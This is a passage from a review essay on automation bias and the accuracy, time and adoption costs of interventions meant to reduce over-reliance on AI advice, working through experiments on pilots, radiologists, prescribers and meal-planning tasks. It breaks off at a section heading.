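# What it costs to reduce over-reliance on AI advice: accuracy, time and willingness to use the system

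## Over-reliance and the three costs of reducing it

Automation bias is the tendency to favour an automated system's output over one's own judgement or over contrary evidence. It occurs wherever people make decisions with a machine's advice in view, such as when a radiologist reads a scan that software has already graded, a doctor prescribes with alerts switched on, or a buyer asks an AI whether a price is fair. One reason to keep a person in such a job is to catch the machine's mistakes, but people catch fewer of them than one might hope. Designers have responded with delays, warnings, displays of uncertainty and rules that the person must answer before seeing the advice. These measures can reduce over-reliance, but they can also make people reject good advice, slow them down or put them off using the system, and these losses are sometimes larger than the gain.

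Psychologists first described automation bias in aircraft cockpits, where by the 1990s computers were plotting routes and diagnosing faults. Mosier, Skitka and colleagues, who published a study of airline pilots in 1998, defined it as the use of automated cues as "a heuristic replacement for vigilant information seeking and processing", as when a pilot reads the computer and skips the instruments. The bias leads to omission errors, in which a person misses a problem because the system did not flag it, and commission errors, in which a person follows a wrong instruction without checking it, or even though other instruments contradict it.

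Skitka, in *Automation*, a report to NASA from the same period, measured both. Eighty students flew simulated flights in which 100 events called for a response. Half the students had a monitoring aid that announced events and recommended what to do, but it stayed silent on six events and gave a wrong instruction on six others. Students with the aid handled 88.7% of the events correctly, against 83.7% for students without it. But on the six unflagged events, students with the aid missed 2.44 on average, against 0.18 for students without it. They also followed an average of 3.92 of the six wrong instructions, although the experimenters had told them that the gauges were always right and the aid was not always right. They underestimated the aid's reliability, putting it at about 82% when it was 94%.

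A tendency is hard to observe directly, so later researchers count behaviour. Over-reliance means following AI advice when it is wrong, and the usual measure is the share of the AI's wrong answers that a person accepts. But someone who accepts a wrong answer might have given the same answer without the AI, in which case the AI did no harm. Under-reliance means rejecting AI advice when it is right and following it would have improved the decision. In *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, Raees and Papangelis (2026) reviewed 22 experiments and found that most now record the person's own answer before showing the AI's advice, so researchers can see who changed their mind. Thirteen of the 22 reported an over-reliance rate and only eight an under-reliance rate, though ten used another measure that also picks up rejected good advice.

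### How far wrong advice pulls people

In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch, Chen and colleagues had 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms and assign each a BI-RADS category, the standard grading that guides follow-up. Each mammogram came with a category supposedly suggested by an AI. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which gave the radiologists reason to trust the system. Twelve of the remaining 40 were wrong.

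| Readers | Number | Correct when the AI was right | Correct when the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 11 | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 11 | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 5 | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped, but even the very experienced group, whose members averaged more than 15 years in the job, got fewer than half of the wrongly labelled images right.

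These numbers probably overstate what happens in a clinic. Sánchez (2026), in *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in diagnosis, points out that the AI was fictitious, that its error rate of 12 in 40 is far above that of systems in clinical use, and that no patient depended on the readings. The researchers also acknowledged, as the trade outlet Diagnostic Imaging reported, that they had not compared these readings with readings made without AI, so some of the twelve images may simply have been hard to read.

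Lyell, Magrabi and colleagues (2017), in *Automation bias in electronic prescribing*, did include that comparison. They asked 120 medical students to prescribe for nine invented patients, each with one dangerous drug or dose planted in the list. Without any alerts, students missed the planted error in 49.1% of cases. With correct alerts, they missed it in 8.3%. When the software failed to flag the real error and flagged a safe drug instead, they missed the error in 77.8% of cases and left out the safe drug in 64.3%. The students had a drug reference available on the same screen and had been told to double-check every alert, yet they did much worse with wrong alerts than with none.

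Removing the advice is still a poor remedy, because correct advice is very useful. Sánchez describes a Swedish screening trial of about 106,000 women in which AI support raised cancer detection from 5.0 to 6.4 per 1,000 and cut the reading workload by 44%. The practical aim is to keep that benefit while reducing the number of wrong decisions caused by the AI's errors.

### Interventions and their costs

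An intervention, in this literature, is a change to the interface, the order of work or the training that aims to reduce over-reliance. The main kinds are these:

- Forcing functions make the person think at the moment of decision, for example by imposing a wait or requiring a first answer.
- Changes to the order of work replace AI-before, where the advice arrives with the question, with AI-after, where it arrives only once the person has given a first answer.
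- Prompts put questions to the person about the advice, or tell them to verify it.
- Warnings and disclaimers remind the person that the system makes mistakes.
- Uncertainty displays show how likely the advice is to be right, or mark the doubtful parts of it.
- Withholding means that the system gives no answer, or only part of one, where a full answer would invite blind acceptance.
- Explanations set out the grounds for the advice so that the person can inspect them.
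- Adaptive interventions appear only when the person seems to trust the system too much or too little.
- Training teaches people, before they start, what kinds of error to expect.

Several sensible-looking ways to reduce over-reliance have failed when tested. In Skitka's second experiment, some students saw the word "Verify" beside each instruction from the aid, some had a second crew member to help them watch, and some were told in training that they must check every instruction. None of this made a measurable difference. Explaining omission and commission errors to students beforehand reduced only commission errors. These students obeyed 2.59 of six wrong instructions, against 3.84 after ordinary training, but missed just as many events that the aid failed to flag. Accountability is another popular suggestion, which Dratsch repeated in RSNA's *AI Bias May Impair Radiologist Accuracy on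 Mammogram* (2023), a press release from the radiological society that published the study. Mosier and colleagues had already tried imposing accountability on pilots, without a significant effect. Pilots who said they felt accountable did check more, but they may have been more careful to begin with.

An intervention that reduces over-reliance can still cost accuracy, time and willingness to use the system. The accuracy cost is the number of correct decisions lost because the intervention makes people reject right advice. The time cost is the extra time each decision takes. This matters a good deal in screening mammography, where saving radiologists work is a large part of the case for using AI, and a rule that makes them spend longer on each image offsets some of that saving.

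The adoption cost is that people become less willing to use the system, or actually use it less. Someone who stops using a system avoids its wrong advice but also loses all of its right advice. The students in Skitka's study would have lost about five points of accuracy by switching their aid off. This cost is the hardest of the three to observe in a laboratory. When everyone in an experiment has to use the system, researchers can only ask participants about their willingness to use it, usually through ratings of trust, usefulness or mental effort.

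### When the gain outweighs the loss

Accuracy is the easiest place to do the sums. Take an AI that is right in a share p of cases. Now split the person's final decisions into two groups, those where the AI was right and those where it was wrong. An intervention raises the percentage of correct decisions in the second group by some number of points, the gain, and lowers it in the first group by some other number, the loss. Right-advice cases make up p of the total and wrong-advice cases make up 1 − p, so the effect on accuracy over all cases is

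net change = (1 − p) × gain − p × loss

Setting the net change to zero and solving for p gives the break-even AI accuracy, above which the intervention loses more correct decisions than it saves:

break-even p = gain ÷ (gain + loss)

Suppose, as a hypothetical example, that requiring people to answer before they see the AI's advice raises their accuracy by 20 points when the AI is wrong and lowers it by 3 points when the AI is right. If the AI is right 75% of the time, the net change is 0.25 × 20 − 0.75 × 3, or +2.75 points. If it is right 90% of the time, the net change is 0.10 × 20 − 0.90 × 3, or −0.7 points. The intervention makes decisions worse overall once the AI is right more than about 87% of the time (20 ÷ 23), even though it looks excellent on the measure most people would use, which is accuracy when the AI is wrong.

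For an intervention to improve overall accuracy, the gain in users' accuracy when the AI is wrong must be more than p ÷ (1 − p) times the loss when the AI is right, where p is the AI's own accuracy. That factor is 3 for an AI that is right 75% of the time, 9 at 90% and 99 at 99%. Experimenters usually use AIs near the bottom of that range, because they need plenty of AI errors to measure anything. The supposed AI in the mammography study was right on 70% of the test images. An intervention that improves overall accuracy under such conditions may well reduce it with a more accurate AI.

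These numbers may not carry over, though, because people who work with a more accurate AI may change how often they check it, which would shift both gain and loss. The gain also counts only corrected decisions, not every rejection of wrong advice, since a radiologist who rejects a wrong BI-RADS category can still pick another wrong one. The formula treats all errors as equally bad, so each term needs a weight where a missed cancer is worse than a false alarm.

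### Following less and choosing better

Over-reliance can fall because people follow all advice less often, or because they get better at discrimination, the ability to tell right advice from wrong. A study that reports only over-reliance cannot separate the two, so its results are not enough to judge whether the intervention is any good.

On a yes-or-no question, rejecting the AI's advice means giving the other answer. If people become 10 percentage points less likely to follow any advice, right or wrong, their accuracy rises by 10 points when the AI is wrong and falls by 10 points when it is right. If the AI is right with probability p, the net change is (1 − 2p) × 10 points, which is negative when p is above 0.5. At p = 0.75, accuracy falls by 5 points. When the AI is right more than half the time, an intervention that reduces reliance can therefore raise accuracy on these questions only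 by making people more selective about which advice they follow.

The overall rate at which people follow advice is therefore a poor guide to how accurate their decisions are. *An Empirical Evaluation of Predicted Outcomes as Explanations in Human-AI Decision-Making* (2022) gives an extreme example in which an AI is right 66.7% of the time and people follow it 66.7% of the time. They score 100% if they reject only the wrong advice, but 33.3% if they reject only right advice.

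In an experiment from November 2026, *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, Mishra, Holstein and colleagues (2026) showed 240 ordinary people 16 used-car listings each from a German site. Each listing had photographs, specifications and an asking price, and participants judged whether the price was reasonable or too high. An AI gave its opinion on each one. The researchers picked the listings so that this opinion matched the verdict of three car experts exactly 75% of the time. Participants had to look at every listing for at least 20 seconds, to stop them from clicking straight through.

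They overrode correct advice in 20.8% of all trials and wrong advice in 9.7%, so an override was more than twice as likely to introduce an error as to remove one. This was largely because there was three times as much correct advice to override. They had some ability to tell the two apart, rejecting about 39% of the wrong advice and 28% of the correct advice. But they were correct in only about 64% of trials, when accepting every suggestion would have given them 75%.

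The four versions of the interface in this experiment make the point about discrimination better still. One group saw only the AI's verdict. Others also saw a written explanation, or separate verdicts from the photographs and from the specifications, or all of these. Between the barest version and the fullest, acceptance of right advice rose from 67.8% to 77.4%, and rejection of wrong advice fell from 43.8% to 35.4%. Accuracy went up by 5.1 points, mostly because people agreed more with an AI that was usually right. (The change on right advice was clear; the change on wrong advice, across the four groups, was within what chance could produce.)

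If a designer worried about over-reliance replaced the fullest interface with the barest, the same figures imply that over-reliance would fall by 8.4 points, but people would also reject 9.6 points more of the right advice. The formula gives 0.25 × 8.4 − 0.75 × 9.6, a net loss of 5.1 points, yet anyone who measured only over-reliance would count the change as a success. The break-even point is an AI accuracy of 0.47, so the change would help only if the AI were wrong more often than right.

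### Why people do not check

People who are able to check advice often don't. One view attributes this to fixed habits of mind, such as avoiding slow thinking and anchoring on an answer already on the screen. In *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022) argue instead that people weigh, not necessarily consciously, the effort of engaging with a task against the ease of accepting the answer. If so, they should check when checking takes much less effort than doing the task themselves and when being right is worth something to them.

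They tested this using mazes, in five studies with 731 participants. Each maze had four possible exits, and a simulated AI picked one of them, correctly in 80% of cases. In some conditions it also highlighted its route. When the AI was wrong, the highlighted route went through a wall, so a person could spot the error by following it.

On small and medium mazes, the highlighted route made no detectable difference to over-reliance. In a small maze, finding the exit oneself is about as quick as checking someone else's path. On large mazes, 50 squares by 50, the route reduced over-reliance and raised accuracy. When the researchers made the same route harder to check by writing it out in words ("left, up, right, up"), over-reliance rose to about the level seen with no explanation. Over-reliance fell to zero when the route turned blue wherever it continued past a wall, though only 15 people saw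 that version. As expected, people also accepted fewer wrong answers when a correct maze paid 50 cents than when it paid one cent.

The researchers had expected the highlighted route to help on medium mazes, but it did not. They had also expected explanations to matter less in the large mazes for people with a high need for cognition, a personality measure of how much someone enjoys effortful thinking, but found no such pattern. A bigger worry is that mazes may not resemble other tasks. Anyone can recognise a path through a wall as an error, and the experimenters made sure that the explanation always exposed it. The explanations in the used-car study were prose arguments for the AI's verdict, with no such obvious error to look for, and they did not measurably improve people's ability to spot wrong advice.

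I think the account is still the most useful one available for predicting an intervention's downsides, because it separates reducing the effort of checking advice from increasing the effort of accepting it. When checking is easier, people get more information about whether a particular piece of advice is right, which they need to tell good advice from bad. Making acceptance more effortful, as forcing functions do, adds no evidence and relies on people to use what they already have.

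 Where checking is expensive, that may not achieve much.

Medical diagnosis is a likely example. Sánchez describes a trial in which 50 physicians worked through written cases, some with access to the language model GPT-4 and some without. Those with access scored 76% and those without scored 74%, a difference that could easily be due to chance, while GPT-4 alone scored 92%. Sánchez suggests that the physicians could not easily tell when to accept the model's answer, because verifying a diagnosis takes much the same reasoning as making one, whereas a radiologist can check a flagged spot on a mammogram by looking at it. The trial did not test that explanation. If it is right, slowing such physicians down would take time and lead them to reject some good advice, without making the model's errors easier to see.

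## Making people wait, ask or decide first: the meal-planning experiment

Slowing people down should work best where a second look is enough to expose the AI's mistake. The experiment that introduced forcing functions to research on AI advice used such a task. In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) asked 199 online workers to make meals lower in carbohydrates, with help from an AI that sometimes overlooked an ingredient in plain view. Forcing functions reduced over-reliance, but the researchers also reported that people gave the worst ratings to the designs that reduced it most. Later writers often repeat both findings. The evidence for the fall in over-reliance is strong on one of the study's two accuracy measures. The evidence that people disliked the forcing functions is weaker than its reputation suggests, and the results also imply a loss of accuracy that the researchers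 did not calculate.

### The task and the designs

Participants looked at pictures of meals and replaced the ingredient highest in carbohydrates with a low-carbohydrate one of similar flavour. They chose which ingredient to remove and which to add from two menus of about ten items each. Someone guessing at random would pick the right ingredient to remove about 10% of the time and get the whole swap right about 1% of the time. One ingredient in every meal had far more carbohydrate than the rest, so there was a clear answer for what to remove. For the substitute, the researchers accepted only the top item in their own ranking, which combined carbohydrate reduction with similarity of flavour molecules.

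The researchers simulated the AI so that they could control its errors. In each block of twelve scored questions, it was right on nine and wrong on three, an accuracy of 75%. Whenever it was wrong, it had failed to recognise the main source of carbohydrate and recommended replacing the second-largest source instead. For a plate of rice, chicken and broccoli, for example, it would miss the rice and suggest replacing the broccoli. Its advice listed the ingredients it had recognised, so anyone who compared the list with the picture could see that the rice was missing.

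Some participants worked without any AI. Others used one of two plain designs, which showed the advice at once along with the estimated carbohydrate reduction and flavour similarity of each substitute. One of these also stated the AI's confidence whenever it was unsure. The three forcing functions presented the same advice and explanation in different ways:

- On demand: the advice stayed hidden until the person clicked a button to see it.
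- Update: the person answered alone, then saw the advice and could change the answer. This is an AI-after design.
- Wait: a message said that the AI was processing the image, and the advice appeared after 30 seconds.

The idea came from medicine, where checklists and "diagnostic time-outs" interrupt a clinician who is about to settle on the obvious answer. Buçinca and colleagues suspected that people decide whether to follow an AI based on a general impression of its competence, rather than weighing each suggestion. Someone who has asked for advice might read it more closely, someone who has already answered might want to know why the AI disagrees, and someone kept waiting might form a guess and test the AI's explanation against it.

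Each participant used two designs, one per block. The researchers found no significant differences among the three forcing functions, or between the two plain designs, so they reported combined results for each group of designs. Judging by the number of answers analysed, only about 44 people used each design, so the study could have missed a fair-sized difference between waiting and deciding first. It therefore provides evidence about forcing functions in general but little help in choosing among them.

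### What forcing gained and what it lost

The table gives the share of correct answers. The researchers did not publish the figures for questions where the AI was right, but those figures can be calculated from the other rows, as shown below.

| | No AI | Plain designs | Forcing functions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carbohydrate source, AI wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Carbohydrate source, AI right (derived) | 40% | 72% | 67% |
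| Carbohydrate source, all questions | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Whole swap, AI wrong | 18% | 3% | 9% |
| Whole swap, AI right (derived) | 17% | 46% | 41% |
| Whole swap, all questions | 17% | 35% | 33% |

Wrong advice did a lot of damage in the plain designs. People working alone found the carbohydrate source on 49% of the questions where the AI would have been wrong, and people who saw its advice found it on 8%. Forcing functions brought this up to 27%, which recovers a little under half of the loss. Over-reliance fell from 64% to 48%. (Some of those remaining cases were probably not the AI's doing, since half of the answers from people with no AI were wrong too.)

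The researchers had predicted that forcing would also improve accuracy over all questions, but it did not. An extra 19 points on a quarter of the questions would have raised overall accuracy by nearly 5 points if nothing else had changed. It rose by only one point, from 56% to 57%, so people must have done worse on the other questions, where the AI was right.

That loss can be calculated from the averages. With the plain designs, people were 56% accurate overall and 8% accurate when the AI was wrong, which was a quarter of the time, so they must have been 72% accurate when it was right ((56 − 0.25 × 8) ÷ 0.75). The same calculation for forcing functions, with 57% overall and 27% on wrong advice, gives 67% on right advice. Forcing therefore raised accuracy by 19 points when the AI was wrong and lowered it by about 5 when it was right, a net gain of 1 point (0.25 × 19 − 0.75 × 5). With those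 effects, forcing would break even if the AI were right about 79% of the time (19 ÷ 24).

These estimates come from rounded averages, which the researchers had adjusted for differences between participants in separate statistical models. Rounding alone means the loss could be anywhere from about 3 to 7 points and the break-even accuracy anywhere from 75% to 84%. Sampling error matters more, because each overall average has a standard error of about two points. The true loss could plausibly be zero or twice the estimate. Still, if the estimates are about right and people behaved the same way with a better AI, one that was right 90% of the time, forcing would lower accuracy by 2.6 points.

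When the whole swap is scored, people got 35% right with the plain designs and 33% with forcing, while over-reliance fell from 30% to 26%. Neither difference was statistically significant. Taken at face value, the averages put the break-even AI accuracy at about 56%. Someone who rejects the AI's suggestion to swap the broccoli still has to pick the best of ten substitutes for the rice without help, and most people who noticed the error did not pick the right one.

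### More selective, or just more sceptical?

For the carbohydrate source, people do seem to have been better at telling right advice from wrong with forcing functions. When the AI was right, people could only be correct by agreeing with it, so their accuracy on those questions is also their rate of agreement. In the plain designs, they agreed with 72% of right advice and 64% of wrong advice, a gap of 8 points. With forcing functions, they agreed with 67% and 48%, a gap of 19 points. The interface changes that Mishra and colleagues tried with used-car listings brought no such improvement.

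Forcing functions can also be compared with hiding the AI's advice at random. If a designer kept a plain design but hid the advice on a random 46% of questions, people would do as well on those questions as people who had no AI. Accuracy on questions where the AI was wrong would rise to 27%, the same as with forcing functions, but accuracy where it was right would fall by about 15 points, and overall accuracy would be roughly 50%. Overall accuracy with forcing functions was 57%, so people were doing something more useful than ignoring the AI at random.

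The forcing functions probably worked partly because the AI's errors were easy to spot. They added no evidence, but the evidence people needed was already on the screen. The maze experiments by Vasconcelos and colleagues suggest that people check AI advice when checking takes little effort, and here it took only a glance at the plate. A person who had spent 30 seconds looking at the rice, or had already picked it as the answer, would have had an obvious objection when the AI proposed replacing the broccoli.

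Making people wait, ask or decide first provides a useful baseline for judging other interventions. Jessica Hullman (2022), in *When are cognitive forcing functions interesting*, suggested using the effect of an interruption to estimate how much over-reliance falls when people simply pay more attention. If a new kind of explanation reduces over-reliance no more than a 30-second wait does, its content may have contributed nothing. In the meal experiment, adding a statement of the AI's confidence to the plain design made no significant difference.

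### Time, and whether people disliked the designs

A 30-second wait on each of 13 questions, including the practice question, adds six and a half minutes to a block. The entire study, with two blocks and several questionnaires, took participants 15 minutes on average. Such waits would be a serious drawback in a real meal-planning app. The researchers did not publish the time people took with each design, so we can't tell how much time asking for advice or answering first added. Later experiments on AI-after designs did measure time.

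On willingness to use the system, the study has more to offer, but less than people often attribute to it. After each block, participants rated four statements from 1 to 5:

- Trust in the AI's suggestions averaged 3.91 for the plain designs and 3.72 for the forcing functions.
- Wanting to use the system frequently averaged 3.78 and 3.62.
- Finding the task difficult averaged 2.86 and 2.84.
- Finding the system complex averaged 2.64 and 2.95.

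Only the difference in complexity was statistically significant. Trust and preference were both lower with forcing, and a larger study might confirm a small drop, but people found the task no harder. They also wanted to use the forcing designs significantly more than to work without AI, which scored 3.13, so these ratings give a designer no reason to choose no AI over a forcing function.

The case for a trade-off therefore rests mostly on correlations. When the AI was wrong, participants who trusted and liked their system more did worse, and those who found the task harder were better at finding the carbohydrate source. Participants who trusted their system more also over-relied on it more when finding that source. These correlations are a good reason not to judge an AI tool by user satisfaction alone.

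It is weak evidence that forcing people to think makes them dislike a system. The researchers assigned designs at random, but they could not assign trust or liking, and several other explanations fit. Participants gave their ratings at the end of each block, so those who had noticed the AI missing the rice had good reason to trust it less. In that case, better performance would have lowered the ratings. People also differ in how much care they take, and a worker hurrying through the study might accept every suggestion and then agree with every favourable statement about the system.

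Another correlation makes the second explanation more believable. People who liked their system more identified the carbohydrate source less often when the AI was right. If liking a system only made people follow its advice, they should have done better on those questions.

Retellings of the experiment tend to drop these distinctions. Communications of the ACM's *Accepting AI's Suggestions Is Harder When You Think* reported, citing Buçinca, that participants disliked the interventions. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) describes stricter forcing functions as improving decision quality but reducing usability, and the intervention as making users consider why a suggestion might be wrong. None of the three designs required this, and decision quality improved only on the questions where the AI was wrong.

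Buçinca and colleagues are partly responsible, since they state the trade-off almost as firmly in the original study's abstract. They also warned that systems with forcing functions "may find less adoption" because users will resist using them. But participants did not have the option to stop using the system, so the experiment could not test that prediction.

### Who benefits

The researchers also asked whether forcing functions mainly help people who already like to think. They measured this trait, called need for cognition, with four questionnaire items and split the participants into two groups at the median score.

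| | High need, plain | High need, forcing | Low need, plain | Low need, forcing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carbohydrate source, AI wrong | 8% | 29% | 9% | 26% |
| Carbohydrate source, all questions | 66% | 68% | 45% | 44% |
| Whole swap, AI wrong | 2% | 11% | 3% | 6% |
| Over-reliance on carbohydrate source | 77% | 57% | 50% | 37% |
| Trust in the AI (1 to 5) | 3.89 | 3.56 | 3.93 | 3.93 |
| Would use frequently (1 to 5) | 3.75 | 3.44 | 3.73 | 3.86 |

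Buçinca and colleagues concluded that forcing functions benefited people with a high need for cognition more than those with a low need, and warned that such designs could widen the gap between the two groups. The high scorers were already far better at the task. When the AI was wrong, they improved significantly on the whole swap, and their over-reliance fell significantly. The corresponding changes for low scorers were not significant.

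But a significant result in one half of a sample and a non-significant result in the other do not show that the halves differ, and the researchers did not report a direct test of the difference. On finding the carbohydrate source, high scorers gained 21 points and low scorers 17, and each of the averages behind those figures has a standard error of about four points. On the whole swap, high scorers gained 9 points and low scorers 3, a wider gap but one that chance could still produce. Both groups seem to have become better at noticing the AI's errors, and high scorers may have been better at repairing them.

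The averages also imply that the improvement came with a larger loss of accuracy on right advice for low scorers. By the same calculation as before, forcing lowered that accuracy from about 85% to 81% among high scorers and from about 57% to 50% among low scorers. With this AI, high scorers end up two points better off overall and low scorers one point worse off, both changes too small to distinguish from zero. In the plain designs, low scorers followed less of the wrong advice than high scorers did, 50% against 77%, so they were not the more gullible group. They followed less of it because they made many more mistakes of their own.

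Unexpectedly, forcing functions significantly lowered trust and preference ratings among high scorers, who gained most from them, but had no significant effect on low scorers' ratings. High scorers may have resented the interruption or noticed more of the AI's errors. The researchers optimistically inferred that people who get less enjoyment from thinking might accept stricter interventions and might benefit from them.

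The on-demand design may not suit that purpose. In a later study of exercise recommendations, *Offline Reinforcement Learning for Adaptive Support in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, Buçinca, Swaroop and colleagues (2026) found that people low in need for cognition seldom asked for optional advice, while high scorers were more than twice as eager to see it. For someone who never clicks the button, an on-demand design is the same as having no AI. In the meal task, that would protect them from wrong advice, but people with no AI found the carbohydrate source on only 42% of all questions, compared with 56% for people using a plain design. The 2021 study does not report how often people clicked, so some of the apparent benefits and drawbacks of forcing may come from people who never saw the advice.

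### How far the result carries

The participants were workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a site for small paid tasks. They earned $2.50 each, and the best performer in each batch received a $3 bonus. The researchers excluded 49 of the 260 recruits for repeatedly choosing ingredients that were not on the plate. People with so little at stake may be unusually ready to accept an answer and move on. If so, forcing functions had more over-reliance to reduce in this group than they would among dietitians. Buçinca and colleagues expected the result to generalise because experts also take mental shortcuts, but they did not test any experts.

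A single short session cannot show how people would behave once the novelty wore off. They might learn to look at their phones during the 30-second wait, or to enter any first answer to get to the advice. Each person also used two designs, which complicates the comparison. Swaroop, Buçinca and colleagues (2025), in *Personalising AI assistance based on overreliance rate*, found signs that the kind of AI help people see first changes how they use the help they see next. Someone who answered alone in the first block may have kept doing so in the second, when the advice appeared at once, and that would make the difference between the designs look smaller than it was.

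Later tests have been less encouraging. In *AI Watchdog* (2026), for example, requiring people to respond in writing to a warning about a manipulative chatbot added no detectable benefit.

The simulated AI also represents current systems poorly, because they can do much more with a photograph of a meal. Mu, Sun and He (2025) tested general-purpose models on their own phone pictures in *Benchmarking and Improving Foundation Model Dietary Estimates from Meal Images*, and the full-size models estimated nutrients better than a model trained specifically for the job. Neither that benchmark nor more recent work used the meal-swap task, but a current model would probably miss a plate's main source of carbohydrate much less often than one time in four. Based on the 2021 figures, forcing would probably do more harm than good if the AI's accuracy were above about 79%.

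The remaining errors may also be harder to notice. In *Small Average Error, Wide Individual Error*, Li (2026) had eight current models estimate how much energy people had eaten from photographs of their trays. Average errors could be small even when estimates for individual meals were far off, and models reported hundreds of kilocalories for a nearly empty tray. A diner can see at once that an AI has missed the rice, but will seldom notice, even after looking at the plate for thirty seconds, that an estimate is 200 kilocalories too high.

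## Prompting people to question AI-written plans, and other later tests

Making people wait for the AI's advice, or give their own answer first, gives them time to find an error but doesn't show them where to look. Later experimenters tried to do that by asking people questions about the AI's work or showing them more of its reasoning. The results are mixed, and two of the papers contain contradictions on important points. I think the best interpretation is that a prompt helps when it directs people to something they can check, and that extra thinking without that direction does little.

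### The writing-plan experiment

Many AI tools now show a plan before writing a long piece, so that the user can catch misunderstandings early. In *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans*, Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) tested whether prompts about the plan help people find its faults. They recruited 214 people online in Britain and the United States, who each reviewed five pieces of AI writing, including an analysis of product reviews, a persuasive essay and a set of meeting minutes. The language model GPT-4o had written every plan and draft in advance. Three of the five plans contained a planted error (a wrong step, a missing step or some irrelevant steps), which carried through into the draft.

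Participants rated how ready the AI's work was, answered a prompt, rated it again and then wrote feedback on it. There were four groups:

- No prompt: people clicked a button to proceed.
- Assumptions: people picked at least one step of the plan and said what the AI had assumed in choosing it, either from multiple-choice options or in their own words.
- What-if: people picked the most critical step and said what would happen if it failed or changed.
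- Both: people answered the assumptions prompt and then the what-if prompt.

The researchers judged reliance from the written feedback. They counted people as over-reliant if they accepted a draft without spotting the planted error, and as under-reliant if they found fault with an error-free one. Nobody did the writing without AI, so these measures cannot show whether the AI had changed anyone's mind.

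Ghosh and colleagues show the rates only in a bar chart, but they describe how the groups ranked and report accuracy estimates from a statistical model that adjusts for differences between people and tasks.

| | No prompt | Assumptions | What-if | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 60 | 45 | 50 | 59 |
| Over-reliance | In between | Lowest | Highest | In between |
| Under-reliance | Highest | Lowest | Second highest | Second lowest |
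| Accuracy, unadjusted | Third | Best | Worst | Second |
| Accuracy, adjusted, as printed | 52% | 33% | 58% | 42% |
| Accuracy, adjusted, if the coding is reversed | 48% | 67% | 42% | 58% |

The researchers concluded that the assumptions prompt reduced over-reliance most, but the only statistically significant difference was between the assumptions and what-if groups. The reported effect size implies a gap of 15 to 20 points. Since the what-if group did worse than the group with no prompt, part of that gap may come from the what-if prompt increasing over-reliance. The test also treated each person's three answers as if they came from different people, which makes chance differences look more reliable than they are.

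The adjusted accuracy figures are harder to explain. As printed, they rank the four groups in the reverse of the unadjusted order, with the assumptions group last. The most likely explanation is that the model predicted mistakes rather than correct answers. That would also explain why its accuracy figures are higher for tasks with planted errors, where the unadjusted figures are lower, and why the researchers describe its output as consistent with the unadjusted results. They do not mention a reversal, though, so the last row of the table is my reconstruction. If it is right, the assumptions group beat the no-prompt group by 19 points. That difference is significant in one of the paper's tests (p = 0.002) but not in another that corrects for multiple comparisons (p = 0.33).

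Uneven dropout may also have affected the results. The researchers assigned people to groups in turn and attributed the unequal group sizes to people leaving early. If the groups started out equal in size, at least 15 people left the assumptions group, and those who stayed may have been more diligent. The prompt probably didn't make people leave, because the group that had to answer both prompts lost hardly anyone.

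### How a prompt could avoid the accuracy cost

Forcing functions in the meal-planning experiment seem to have made people reject some good advice along with the bad. In the writing experiment, the assumptions group had the lowest rates of both accepting bad advice and rejecting good advice. If that pattern is real, the loss term in the break-even formula is zero or negative, and the prompt would improve decisions however accurate the AI was. This would matter because the AI's work was sound in only two tasks out of five, so a prompt that merely made people more suspicious would also look good.

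The evidence for lower under-reliance is weak. No two groups differed significantly, and the measure is based on two tasks, one of them a warm-up with a 45-word library notice. By my estimate, the gap between the assumptions and no-prompt groups would have had to be nearly 20 points for the experiment to detect it reliably.

Still, it could plausibly happen, because naming an assumption gives people something to compare with the task they were set. They might find that the plan assumes information missing from the source material, which is a fault, or that the assumption matches the instructions, which is a reason to accept the step. In a separate set of 12 interviews, one participant skimmed the product-review draft without knowing how to begin checking it. The assumptions prompt led this person back to a step of the plan that relied on information nobody had supplied.

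The assumptions prompt may also have helped because it gave people extra information about each plan they examined. GPT-4o wrote the prompt's multiple-choice options, including a statement of what each step took for granted, while the what-if questions came from a fixed template. The comparison therefore can't separate the effect of this information from the effect of thinking about assumptions. A what-if prompt with equally specific options might have worked just as well.

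Another possibility is that the researchers' bonus for high-quality feedback led people with no prompt to invent faults in good drafts so they had something to write. Ordinary users get no such bonus, so their under-reliance without a prompt might be lower to begin with, which would leave less for a prompt to reduce.

### Effort, trust and what people preferred

Overall mental effort did not differ significantly between the four groups. People rated the assumptions prompt the least demanding of the three prompts, but the difference was significant only in comparison with the double prompt. The researchers did not report how long each prompt took.

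The experiment provides little evidence about trust. The groups had similar general trust in AI tools beforehand. The closest measure afterwards is how often people changed their rating of the AI's readiness, which counts changes in either direction. The assumptions group changed its ratings most often, and significantly more often than the group with no prompt, but this difference was no longer significant after the researchers adjusted for personal characteristics and repeated answers.

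In Ghosh and colleagues' study, helpfulness ratings for the what-if and assumptions prompts did not differ significantly, and people rated the double prompt above both. These results do not support the paper's claim that people found the what-if prompt more helpful even though it worked less well than the assumptions prompt. In the interviews, each person tried both single prompts and the version without one. Six preferred assumptions, four preferred what-if and one preferred no prompt. For everyday tools, five wanted assumptions, three wanted what-if, two wanted both and two wanted neither. This mildly suggests that adding a prompt would do little to reduce people's willingness to use the system, but twelve people in hour-long paid sessions cannot show whether anyone would leave the prompt switched on.

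### Showing part of the reasoning

If a prompt works by making errors easier to check, hiding some of the AI's reasoning should be a poor way to make people think. De Jong, Paananen and colleagues tested partial explanations in *Cognitive Forcing for Better Decision-Making* (2025). In one study, 264 people looked for the shortest path through a network whose links had different lengths. In another, 210 people corrected spelling and grammar in short passages. Everyone saw a suggested solution with no explanation, a partial one or a full one. The partial explanation was meant to make people fill in the rest and so engage with the suggestion instead of accepting it unchecked.

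Partial explanations reduced over-reliance compared with none. But by *AI Watchdog*'s summary, they reduced it less than full explanations did. A designer who held back part of the explanation to make people work harder would therefore give up some protection against wrong advice.

This fits the maze experiments of Vasconcelos and colleagues, in which explanations helped when they made checking much easier than solving the problem. A person can easily check a complete path through a network for gaps and add it up, but with only half a path they still have to solve much of the original problem.

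### Questions and confidence displays for diabetic meals

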